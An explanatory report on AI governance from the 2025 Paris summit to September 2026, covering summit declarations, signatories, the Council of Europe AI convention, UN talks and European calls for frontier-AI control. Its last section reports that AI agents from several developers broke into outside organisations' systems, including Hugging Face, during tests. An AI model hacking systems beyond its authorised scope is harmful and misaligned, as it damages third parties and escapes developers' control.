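€150 billion pledged by companies and investors + €50 billion added through InvestAI = €200 billion

Three quarters of InvestAI's €200 billion was a private pledge that the Commission welcomed but did not control. The Commission's first contribution was to come from existing EU programmes, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). Member states could add money from their regional funds. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) reported that the initiative "had reached" €200 billion, although that figure was still a target.

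The initiative included a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, to train very large models in Europe. Many of these models would probably fall under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk, so the Commission was preparing to fund the kind of model that worried it most as a regulator. The two roles are compatible, but funding these models gives the Commission a reason to want rules that European developers can afford to follow.

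Macron made a separate announcement of about €109 billion in private investment for France.

### Vance's case against European regulation

US Vice President JD Vance spoke on 11 February, three weeks after taking office. In *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, he said he had not come to talk about AI safety but "to talk about AI opportunity". He compared AI to the steam engine and argued that this new industrial revolution would never happen if regulators deterred people from taking the necessary risks.

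Vance was particularly critical of two EU laws. He said the General Data Protection Regulation burdened small technology companies with "endless legal compliance costs" and drove some of them out of the EU, as Duball reported in *Deregulation, competition take center stage at AI Action Summit*. He also criticized the Digital Services Act, which makes online platforms responsible for dealing with illegal and harmful content. He agreed that governments should protect children from predators online, but objected to rules that keep adults from an opinion "the government thinks is misinformation", as quoted in CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris*.

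He also said the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. Without naming China, he warned allies that cheap technology from authoritarian states would let those states into the allies' information infrastructure.

European leaders had reasons beyond AI to take Vance seriously. According to the Los Angeles Times, he had earlier suggested that the United States might reconsider its NATO commitments if Europe cracked down on Elon Musk's platform X.

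The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a rejection of precautionary European regulation. But the speech was incomplete as an argument about frontier AI. The laws Vance criticised deal with personal data and online platforms, and by Duball's account he did not mention the AI Act. His general point about risk also depends on which risks a rule prevents. Europe loses something if a start-up abandons a useful medical product because of paperwork, but a rule works as intended if a developer delays a model because tests showed it could help people build weapons. Vance treated regulation mainly as a burden and did not explain how governments should tell these cases apart.

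### How European leaders answered

Macron and Virkkunen had conceded part of Vance's argument the day before he spoke. "We will simplify," Macron told the summit, and said Europe had to "resynchronise with the rest of the world". He promised AI and data centres the fast procedures that France had used to rebuild Notre-Dame after the fire. Virkkunen told Reuters that the EU had "too much overlapping regulation" and would reduce the burden on industry, according to Gulf Times.

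On 11 February von der Leyen defended the AI Act on business grounds, saying it gave companies one set of safety rules for 450 million people instead of 27 national ones. She added that safety was in the interest of business and promised to cut red tape. This was a reasonable reply to Vance's complaint about compliance costs, at least if national governments would otherwise have passed their own laws, but it did not show that the rules were as light as they could be.

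In his closing speech, Macron said people would reject AI as unreliable if nobody regulated it. Vance missed this reply because he had left after his own speech, according to *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025). Macron also presented Europe as a "third way" that would regulate AI without stifling it or depending too heavily on the United States or China.

Observers interpreted the Europeans' statements differently. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) concluded that EU leaders now cared mainly about competition. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* emphasised Macron's defence of regulation and quoted him as saying, "We need these rules for AI to move forward." Both readings have support, because the leaders wanted to keep the rules and make them easier to follow. Brian Chen of Data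 & Society, an American research organisation, worried that, under pressure from the United States and elsewhere, simplifying the rules would weaken protections. By the end of 2026 the EU had delayed many rules for high-risk systems but kept those for frontier models.

### Who signed the Paris statement

Sources differ on the number of signatories. The Brussels Times counted 58 countries, the BBC reported 60, and Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) gave 61 two days after the summit. *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, by Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, gave 57.

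The French presidency's lists explain most of the difference in signatory counts. The English version numbers its states up to 58 but lists Estonia twice, so it names only 57. The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) lists Estonia once and adds Cambodia, which makes 58. The EU and the African Union Commission bring the total to 60. Neither list supports the figure of 61 countries, though others may have signed later.

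The table groups the European states on the French list. The non-EU countries in its second and third rows all belong to the Council of Europe.

| Group | States |
|---|---|
| EU member states that signed | All 27 |
| Non-EU members of the Council of Europe that signed | Armenia, Monaco, Norway, Serbia, Switzerland, Ukraine |
| Non-EU members of the Council of Europe that did not sign | Albania, Andorra, Azerbaijan, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, San Marino, Türkiye, United Kingdom |
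| Other European signatory | Vatican |

Only six EU members had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in their own names. Norway, which was not on the Bletchley Park list, signed in Paris. Türkiye had endorsed both the Bletchley Declaration and the ministers' statement in Seoul, so its absence from the French list is more noticeable than that of countries such as Andorra, which had signed neither. The list gives no reasons for these absences, and some governments may not have attended.

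The two versions also describe the EU's signature differently. The French one lists the European Union, while the English one lists the "European Commission (and the 27 member states)". Ministers had authorised the Commission to endorse the text on behalf of the Union, so the French wording is more accurate. The English version also includes organisations such as the OECD, the AI platform Hugging Face and the European consumer group BEUC, which may have added to the confusion over the totals.

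China signed, which surprised some observers, but the United States did not, so France and India had the support of only one of the two leading AI powers. The summit therefore fell short of its aim, which the Commission had described beforehand as a "global consensus on an ethical approach" to developing AI.

### Why the United States and the United Kingdom declined

Reuters reported that the US government gave no immediate explanation for its refusal, and the Law Gazette wrote that it declined to give its reasons. Journalists looked for an explanation in Vance's speech. This was reasonable, since he opposed international pressure on American companies and the signatories called for more cooperation on governance. But he did not identify which passages of the statement his government rejected.

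The British government said that it agreed with much of the statement, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and needed a better answer to "harder questions around national security". Starmer's spokesperson said the country would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest". Twycross (2025), a British minister, repeated both objections five months later in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. She added that the government still intended to introduce AI legislation and that the legislation should fit within a broader global approach to AI security.

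The national security objection has some support. A footnote limits the Paris statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". But governments at Bletchley Park had discussed cyberattacks and biological risks within those same limits, and the Paris text mentions neither. The British institute also replaced "safety" with "security" in its name that same month, which fits the government's stated priorities.

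The objection about governance is less convincing. The Bletchley Declaration, which a British government wrote and promoted, also left governance largely open. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly" the government disagreed with.

Many people suspected that Britain was following Washington. Downing Street denied this and said the decision was about the balance between "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). UKAI, a British trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it left room to work closely with American partners. UKAI also questioned how the industry could be environmentally responsible while needing more energy. The environment was probably not the government's reason for refusing, because the United Kingdom signed a separate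 agreement on sustainability at the same summit, as well as one on cybersecurity.

British and European regulators continued to work together. During the summit, the data protection authorities of France, Ireland and the United Kingdom joined those of Australia and South Korea in a statement on reducing AI risks. They agreed, for example, that developers should build privacy into AI systems from the start.

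### The dispute over safety

The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the statement, which it considered too vague and unambitious, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Civil society groups had used the same phrase about the Bletchley Park summit, though for a different reason.

Critics disagreed on what a government worried about safety should do. The Future of Life Institute wanted countries to withhold their signatures, but Andrew Dudfield of the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact said Britain risked its "hard-won credibility" on safe AI by not signing. Tasioulas and his colleagues at Oxford also thought Paris had missed an opportunity for global governance, but they welcomed its move away from the language of AI safety. French Admiral Pierre Vandier, a senior NATO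 commander, described the danger in stronger terms than the statement, warning that people would one day have to find ways to control AI or "lose control of everything".

The organisers argued that AI policy should cover much more than severe risks. Their *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* called for AI systems that "serve everyone" under inclusive governance. Von der Leyen defended this approach, saying that the earlier summits had laid the groundwork for safety and that it was now time for action. The signed statement itself said that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety".

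The organisers had a good case for widening the guest list and the agenda. A worker who loses a job to AI has a legitimate interest in the technology even if it never causes a catastrophe. Seven African states signed in Paris, and many of the projects there were more immediately useful to them than a threshold for dangerous models.

Governments could have broadened the agenda without saying less about severe risks. They could have asked which companies had published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul, or set a date for a review, but they only "noted" the commitments. The critics were therefore right that the series had lost momentum on its original subject, though the statement did not cancel any earlier agreements.

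### What the Commission did to its rules after Paris

On 11 February, the day Vance spoke, the Commission adopted its 2025 work programme, which included a plan to withdraw its proposal for an AI Liability Directive. The directive would have made it easier for people to win compensation for harm caused by AI. The Commission's official reason was that it saw no prospect of an agreement.

The decision was almost certainly not a response to Vance, despite its timing, because the Commission prepares such programmes well in advance. According to Duball, Politico had already reported that this one would probably drop some long-debated digital proposals. Virkkunen linked simpler rules to complaints from industry, as she had before Vance's speech.

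A more general American influence is harder to rule out. Gulf Times reported that Trump's reversal of his predecessor's AI policy had increased pressure on the EU to regulate lightly. European companies also wanted lighter rules, so Commission officials could act on their complaints and please the Trump administration at the same time.

The withdrawal did not change the AI Act, whose duties for frontier models began to apply that August. A liability law would instead have given injured people a better chance in court. The withdrawal mattered most for ordinary users and small businesses, who rarely have the technical evidence to prove that an AI system caused their loss.

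### Who represented Europe in New Delhi

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, from 16 to 20 February 2026, with an exhibition running until 21 February. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), many participants hoped that "middle powers" could gain more influence over AI and keep a few American and Chinese companies from taking most of the benefits. This hope was close to Macron's idea of a third way, and he travelled to New Delhi for the summit.

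The Commission sent Virkkunen, who endorsed the declaration for the EU. She ranked below von der Leyen, who had led the EU delegation in Paris. Von der Leyen had been in New Delhi a few weeks earlier for an EU-India summit, so her absence in February is weak evidence of how interested she is in AI.

India emphasised investment as strongly as the French had. Fortune's headline described a $200 billion boost, coincidentally the same figure von der Leyen had announced in euros. Fortune found the week much weaker on binding commitments and reported that some people who hoped for a real change in global AI governance left with mixed feelings.

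### What the New Delhi Declaration said and who signed it

The declaration came out on Saturday 21 February, a day later than expected. It has seven "chakras", or pillars:

- access to AI resources such as computing power
- economic growth and social good
- secure and trusted AI
- AI for science
- social empowerment
- human capital, including skills
- resilient and energy-efficient systems

Security and trust were one of seven pillars in New Delhi, compared with one of five themes in Paris. The declaration presents secure, trustworthy and robust AI as a foundation for "maximizing societal and economic benefits", as quoted by Daily Sabah. The argument is similar to the one in Paris, that AI should be made safe so that people can benefit from using it. At Bletchley Park, governments had wanted to prevent catastrophic harm for its own sake.

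The voluntary projects included one to pool AI research capabilities internationally. Such projects could help European researchers, and the EU could support them without changing its laws. But they gave the EU no new way to influence how American or Chinese companies test their models.

The number of signatories grew after the summit. Daily Sabah gave 86 countries and two international organisations, which ThePrint (2026) identified as the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. By 26 February there were 89 countries and the EU, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later gave a total of 91 countries and organisations, which fits if the agricultural fund is added:

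89 countries + the EU + the agricultural fund = 91

Some reports wrote of "88 countries", but that number included the two organisations.

| | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Signed | Signed |
| EU member states | All 27 signed | France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among the signatories |
| United Kingdom | Did not sign | Signed |
| United States | Did not sign | Signed |
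| China | Signed | Signed |
| Russia | Did not sign | Signed |

### Why the United States and the United Kingdom signed this time

The lack of concrete commitments probably made the New Delhi Declaration easier to accept, but the Paris statement was not binding either, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Washington may also have preferred the wording. According to Vikaspedia, the New Delhi text emphasises respect for national sovereignty, whereas governments in Paris had called for "global reflection" on a long list of subjects, including gender equality and intellectual property. A government that objects to foreign rules for its companies would find the emphasis on sovereignty more attractive.

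Britain signed the New Delhi Declaration, although it does not seem much clearer than the Paris statement, which the government had rejected partly for its lack of practical clarity on global governance. Both decisions matched those of the United States, but this is only weak evidence for the suspicion that Britain followed the American lead, since many governments signed in New Delhi for their own reasons. British ministers may also have wanted good relations with India, or may have regretted the criticism they received after Paris.

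In New Delhi, the EU and its closest partners again agreed on a common text. Governments could agree because they avoided, even more than before, the questions that divided them, such as whether companies should have to test their most capable models before release. The EU kept its own answers to these questions in the AI Act but did not persuade the other signatories to adopt them.

### The next summit in Geneva

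Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Switzerland will be the third European host in the series, after the United Kingdom and France, and the second from outside the EU. The summit is separate from the United Nations dialogue held there in July 2026.

Switzerland has taken part in the summits since Bletchley Park but is not a member of the international network of testing institutes. If Swiss officials want to bring frontier risks back to the centre of the agenda, they will need technical help from member governments.

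The EU can offer some of that help through the AI Office, and France and the United Kingdom have their own institutes, but none of them can set the agenda for the Swiss. The Commission will again need the Council's approval before it endorses the final text, so an early Swiss draft would give all 27 EU governments, including those that do not send a minister to Geneva, a better chance to influence the wording.

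## The Council of Europe treaty and the United Nations talks, 2024 to July 2026

While the summits produced declarations, the Council of Europe wrote a binding treaty, the Framework Convention on AI. The United Nations opened talks to all 193 of its members. By the summer of 2026, the treaty had only one ratification, and the UN talks had drawn very large attendance but produced no commitments.

### What the Convention asks of governments

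Foreign ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. The Council of Europe's 46 members had worked on it for two years with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States and the Vatican, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*.

The Convention covers AI systems from design to decommissioning, as CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains. It sets general aims and leaves each government to choose the laws that achieve them. The main duties are:

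- uphold principles such as transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability
- give people a way to complain, and enough information to do so, when an AI system significantly affects their human rights
- identify, assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with testing before first use where appropriate
- consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban

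If a public job centre used AI to decide who loses a benefit, the government would have to make sure that someone had checked the system for discrimination and that claimants could find out enough about the decision to contest it.

No court enforces the Convention. Governments will report to a Conference of the Parties on what they have done. They will also use the conference to discuss how to interpret the text and whether to amend it.

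### How negotiators treated companies and national security

The hardest question was whether the treaty should bind private companies. The United States wanted it to cover only public bodies unless a government chose otherwise, and the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel took a similar view. The Commission wanted companies included because the EU was about to regulate them through the AI Act.

The compromise applies the Convention fully to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For all other companies, each government declares whether it will apply the Convention's principles and duties to them directly or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose.

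The EU and Ukraine have chosen different ways to address risks from companies, according to their declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU will apply the convention's principles and duties to companies through the AI Act. Ukraine says it will take other appropriate measures but does not specify them. A government that chooses Ukraine's method must still address these risks, but it has a lot of freedom in deciding how.

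This matters for frontier AI because most leading developers are American companies, and the United States could choose the looser method if it ever ratified the treaty.

Governments also kept national security out of the treaty, which suited the EU's member states as well as the Americans. The exclusion is broader than the AI Act's because it covers any activity "related to" the protection of national security interests, not just systems used exclusively for that purpose. If an intelligence agency uses a commercial chatbot, the chatbot's developer still has to follow the AI Act, but the treaty does not cover the agency's use of it. The treaty also excludes national defence.

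European negotiators accepted weaker clauses in the treaty partly to keep the United States' support. The Biden administration signed it, but its successor rejects global governance of AI, so Europe has so far gained little from Washington in return. The flexible wording may have made the treaty easier for other countries to sign.

### How much of frontier risk the treaty covers

The Convention has no specific rules for frontier models. It sets no threshold for training compute and does not require outside experts to test whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It creates no system for warning other countries about a dangerous result and gives no international body the power to stop a model's release.

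The treaty's general terms still cover some severe risks. An AI system that disabled hospitals would threaten people's lives and therefore their human rights, so a government would have to include that possibility in its risk management. The duty to consider bans could also apply to a frontier system.

The treaty leaves out AI systems that are still in development, except where testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Under that exception, the treaty could plausibly cover a test such as the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, while it is uncertain whether the AI Act does. The treaty may not settle the matter in the EU, however, because the Council of the European Union decided that the Union would implement it "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law.

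That decision means the treaty adds few new duties for companies in the EU. Its main effect there is to limit how far lawmakers can weaken the AI Act. They can still amend the act, as they did in the 2026 omnibus, but removing too many protections could put the EU in breach of the treaty.

### From mandate to ratification

In November 2022, the Council of the EU authorised the Commission to negotiate the treaty, when the AI Act was still a proposal. For more than a year, EU officials negotiated in Strasbourg while lawmakers in Brussels debated the law that was supposed to implement the treaty. The Commission therefore had a strong reason to keep the treaty general, since a detailed text might have contradicted the final Act.

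| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 November 2022 | The Council authorises negotiations |
| 28 August 2024 | The Council authorises signature, four weeks after the AI Act enters into force |
| 5 September 2024 | The EU signs in Vilnius |
| 3 June 2025 | The Commission proposes that the EU conclude the treaty |
| 23 July 2025 | Member states start a written vote on asking for Parliament's consent |
| 2 February 2026 | Two parliamentary committees recommend consent |
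| 11 March 2026 | Parliament consents |
| 21 April 2026 | The Council approves the treaty for the Union |
| 15 May 2026 | The EU ratifies in Chișinău, Moldova |

The EU was among the first ten signatories in Vilnius, along with Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom and the United States (Eunews, 2024).

The AI Act was already in force by the time of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), so the Commission could cite it as a complete set of common rules when claiming exclusive competence. Ministers agreed. As the legal basis, they used Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU make rules for the single market. The EU thus joined a human rights treaty through its single-market powers, because the AI Act also rests largely on them.

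The European Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees handled the file together, according to Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026).

### Why the treaty is not yet in force

The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. It takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January 2027, for example, the treaty would take effect on 1 May.

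According to the Council of Europe (2026), the treaty had 21 signatories by 15 June 2026, when Albania signed. In mid-October, the EU's ratification was still the only one listed in the Dutch Treaty Database.

The EU's claim of exclusive competence makes the remaining condition harder to meet. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not towards the three. Its 27 member states do belong, but they are not joining separately. The three ratifications must therefore come from the other members:

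46 − 27 = 19

Fifteen of these 19 countries have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not. Letting EU member states join alongside the Union is a fallback, but it does not help yet because it depends on voting rules that the parties will agree only after the treaty enters into force. For now, the EU depends on three of these 19 countries to ratify the treaty before it can take effect.

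Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the treaty themselves, but France, Germany and Italy are included only through the EU's signature. The Council of Europe counts "all G7 members" among the signatories in its publicity.

### How the UN created its panel and its dialogue

In September 2024, governments promised in the UN's Global Digital Compact to set up a scientific panel and regular talks on AI. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the details, and the General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025. It created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet companies, researchers and civil society groups.

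The EU has no vote in the Assembly, and Denmark, which then held the Council presidency, spoke for it. The Danish representative said the EU had consistently prioritised the Panel's independence and the participation of non-governmental groups, according to the United Nations' summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States let the AI resolution pass. At the same meeting it demanded a vote on an unrelated text and cast the only vote against it, so it probably chose to stay silent on AI.

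The American position hardened within a month. The UN launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. That week Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said his government would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI, Axios (2025) reported.

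On 12 February 2026 the Assembly held a recorded vote on the Panel's members at the request of the United States. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe voted in favour.

The statements in the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) show different concerns:

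- **The United States** called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate.
- **Cyprus** spoke for the EU and its member states and asked the experts to protect the Panel's scientific excellence and independence. Fifteen other countries joined this statement, including Norway, Switzerland, Canada and South Korea.
- **The United Kingdom** spoke for itself. It wanted the Panel to agree on how it would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.
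- **Ukraine** supported the Panel and joined the EU's statement, but it abstained because of the Russian expert, who it said had links to a state-owned bank.

### The Europeans on the Panel

At least ten of the 40 experts come from EU countries, according to IISD: two from Germany and one each from Austria, Belgium, Finland, France, Italy, Latvia, Poland and Spain. That is at least a quarter of the Panel, while EU countries make up about 14% of the UN's members. UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel* lists Joëlle Barral of France, Mark Coeckelbergh of Belgium and Aleksandra Korolova of Latvia among the members.

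The experts serve in a personal capacity, so the EU can't give them instructions. They may also work outside the country they are listed for. Anna Korhonen is listed for Finland but is a professor at Cambridge, as the European research network ELLIS noted.

The Panel's co-chairs are the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, who had led the scientific report from the summit series and helped draft the EU's Code of Practice. European officials therefore had good reason to expect the Panel to take severe risks seriously.

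The Panel presented its preliminary report in Geneva. It found, among other things, that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods for controlling the agents lagged behind. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) add in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations, because they thought these would politicise the Panel's evidence.

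### What the EU said in Geneva

Estonia and El Salvador co-chaired the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, hoped it would be "AI's San Francisco moment", according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). He was presumably referring to the signing of the UN Charter there in 1945.

In a more modest statement for the EU and its member states, published by the EEAS, Roberto Viola asked governments to base their discussions on independent science and to keep the Panel free from outside pressure. He also wanted companies, researchers and civil society groups to have a real part in the talks, and warned against a "race to the bottom" in which countries pursue technical progress whatever the consequences.

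Frontier safety took up little of the statement. Viola used the term "frontier AI" twice. He first used it to introduce a passage about opportunities, such as designing proteins and finding new uses for existing drugs. The second time, he said recent developments had shown the importance of "timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness". He may have meant the dispute over access to Claude Mythos, which was still unresolved. The Hugging Face break-in happened a few days after he spoke.

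Viola also warned that people could use AI to look for weaknesses in power grids, but he spent more time on children's safety, energy use, financial risk and payment for artists and journalists. He did not mention biological weapons, testing before release or the loss of human control over AI.

Without naming the AI Act, he described it as "uniform risk-based AI rules" that intervene only where the risk is "too high or unacceptable". This made the Act sound lighter than it is, because it also puts duties on providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk. The description would have reassured governments worried about the cost of regulation. It also left out the Act's rules on systemic risk, the part most relevant to frontier AI.

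The statement did not propose common limits on dangerous models, compulsory tests or the international alert system that von der Leyen had suggested at Bletchley Park. Viola also did not propose a new institution, an idea that Europeans took up in September. He did not invite other countries to join the AI Convention, although the EU had ratified it seven weeks earlier and it needed more ratifications to enter into force.

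In its short opening statement on behalf of 28 parties, the EU mentioned its investments in supercomputers but not the Convention. This looks like a missed opportunity, even though the statement had little room for a detailed treaty plan.

Viola's statement was also in some tension with the Panel's report. He said that only rigorous, internationally validated evidence gives policymakers a solid basis for decisions, while the Panel warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. The EU's AI Act is closer to the Panel's view, because its compute threshold applies before anyone has proved that a model is dangerous.

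### The American and Chinese positions, and the outcome

The United States attended the meeting it had called an overreach, but only at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. A month earlier, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), a State Department official had opposed global AI standards but seen some value in coordinating on "real-world harms". That position may have left room for the information-sharing that Viola mentioned.

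China wanted a much larger role for the UN. Ambassador Jia Guide called it the "main channel" and emphasised help for countries with less AI capacity, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). He also defended "digital sovereignty", meaning a country's right to choose its AI products without having to take sides. Viola spoke of a "sovereign AI ecosystem" too, but he meant computing capacity in Europe.

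| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the UN | A place to discuss evidence and share experience | No authority over AI | The main channel for AI governance |
| Emphasis in Geneva | Independent science, trust and protection from harm | Adoption, growth and liberty | Capacity building and free choice of products |
| Binding rules proposed in these speeches | None | None | None |

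The co-chairs wrote a summary in place of a declaration negotiated by governments. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the summary's four areas of "emerging convergence". The co-chairs found broad agreement that AI has both benefits and wide-ranging effects on society, that gaps in computing power and skills need investment, that human rights and children need protection, and that no government or company can govern AI alone.

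The EU could be satisfied with the passages on children, human rights and wide participation. China's priority, capacity building, appears in two of the four areas. The co-chairs called the UN a "distinctive convening platform", a smaller role than the main channel China wanted, but a larger one than the United States was willing to accept in February. None of the four areas deals specifically with frontier models.

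The emphasis on capacity reflected what governments had asked for. In more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. A European government that wanted to talk mainly about catastrophic risk therefore had more support among researchers and campaigners than among other governments.

### Everyone, or only the most capable states?

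The UN argues for a universal forum on the grounds that the countries most exposed to AI's effects have had the least say in how others govern it. A cyberattack or an engineered disease can reach a country that has never trained a large model. Governments are also more likely to respect rules they helped write.

Attendance in Geneva supported this argument. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, 163 countries sent delegations and more than 60 ministers attended. About 30 UN members did not send a delegation, although Viola and several others described the meeting as a gathering of all members. Even so, far more countries took part than the 28 that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

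*Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock, the German president of the General Assembly, as saying that finding agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". The UN has turned to a smaller group for some of its work. In July its telecommunications agency helped launch a commission of about 44 leaders, UN officials and company heads, with Estonia and Iceland among its members. Civil society groups and academics complained that it did not include them.

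Supporters of small groups can also cite the Panel's own figures. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. Strict limits agreed by the other 191 UN members would therefore cover only about a tenth of it. A few governments can also exchange secret test results, which they would not do at a meeting of 3,000 people.

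That argument is strong for a group that includes both the United States and China, but few existing groups do. China does not belong to the G7 or the network of safety institutes. It is building a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries, none of them Western, had signed the founding agreement by July. MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026) reports that the chair's statement from the Shanghai conference where they signed called for stronger safeguards for frontier models. China does therefore discuss frontier safeguards, but it proposed to do so in an organisation that Europeans were not part of.

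In June 2026 the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Some participants in a Brookings discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised feared that rival groups of countries would divide AI governance between the United States and China.

A small group that includes the United States and China is better placed to agree limits on dangerous models, because any agreement without them would leave out most of the hardware. The UN is better suited to building a common body of evidence and giving other countries a voice. One speaker at Brookings said its most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, as a conductor does an orchestra. The UN also matters to Europe because a deal between Washington and Beijing could leave the Europeans out, whereas in the General Assembly the EU's members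 have 27 votes and can gather allies, as they did in February.

The UN process may be short-lived. The Panel's members serve until February 2029, but the Assembly has so far authorised only one more Dialogue, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair it, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, so Europe will no longer have a co-chair.

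## European calls for international control, September 2026

In Geneva in July 2026, the EU asked other governments to share evidence and experience but proposed no new institution. By late September, the President of the European Commission and the leaders of 12 European countries wanted UN members to explore creating one for frontier AI.

### What changed the mood

Over the summer, developers disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic and Meta also reported hacks by their models, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Because these hacks affected real organisations, governments could no longer treat the danger as hypothetical.

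On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned publicly that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him, according to Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026).

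US President Donald Trump played down the dangers of AI and wrote that there was a conspiracy against it, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Weniger Tempo bei KI*. European leaders who wanted more control of frontier AI could therefore cite the leading American companies in support, but not the American government.

### What von der Leyen meant by pacing

In her annual State of the Union speech to the European Parliament on 16 September, Ursula von der Leyen warned that models in development would allow hacking on a new level and that adversaries would soon have them. She was also worried about self-improving models, which can help build more capable versions of themselves. She said she would invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to "pace the frontier".

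The phrase came from Amodei. Business Standard reported that von der Leyen had backed calls for a "pause", which is stronger than what she said. She told Parliament that the chief executives of the most advanced companies thought it was time to slow down on self-improving models. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists only a discussion about supporting "ongoing industry efforts". Pacing here means that companies slow themselves down with help from public authorities. Stanciuc (2026) understood the plan the same way in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*.

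Von der Leyen did not explain what help she had in mind. It could include guidance on competition law, which the Commission enforces in the EU, because rival companies might worry that agreeing to slow down together would break it. She also did not say how anyone would check that a company had slowed down.

Her main argument was that "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too". Executives deserve some attention when they ask for limits on their most valuable products. But a general slowdown can also benefit a company that is ahead by making it harder for rivals to catch up.

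*What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes critics with different complaints. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute objected to Amodei's rhetoric being "copied almost wholesale". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, accused the Commission of praising guardrails after working with industry to deregulate. His criticism applies better to AI products than to frontier models, because the 2026 omnibus left the rules for frontier models in place. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute found the speech unusually direct but said it lacked clear red lines and a plan for systems that nobody can show to be under human control.

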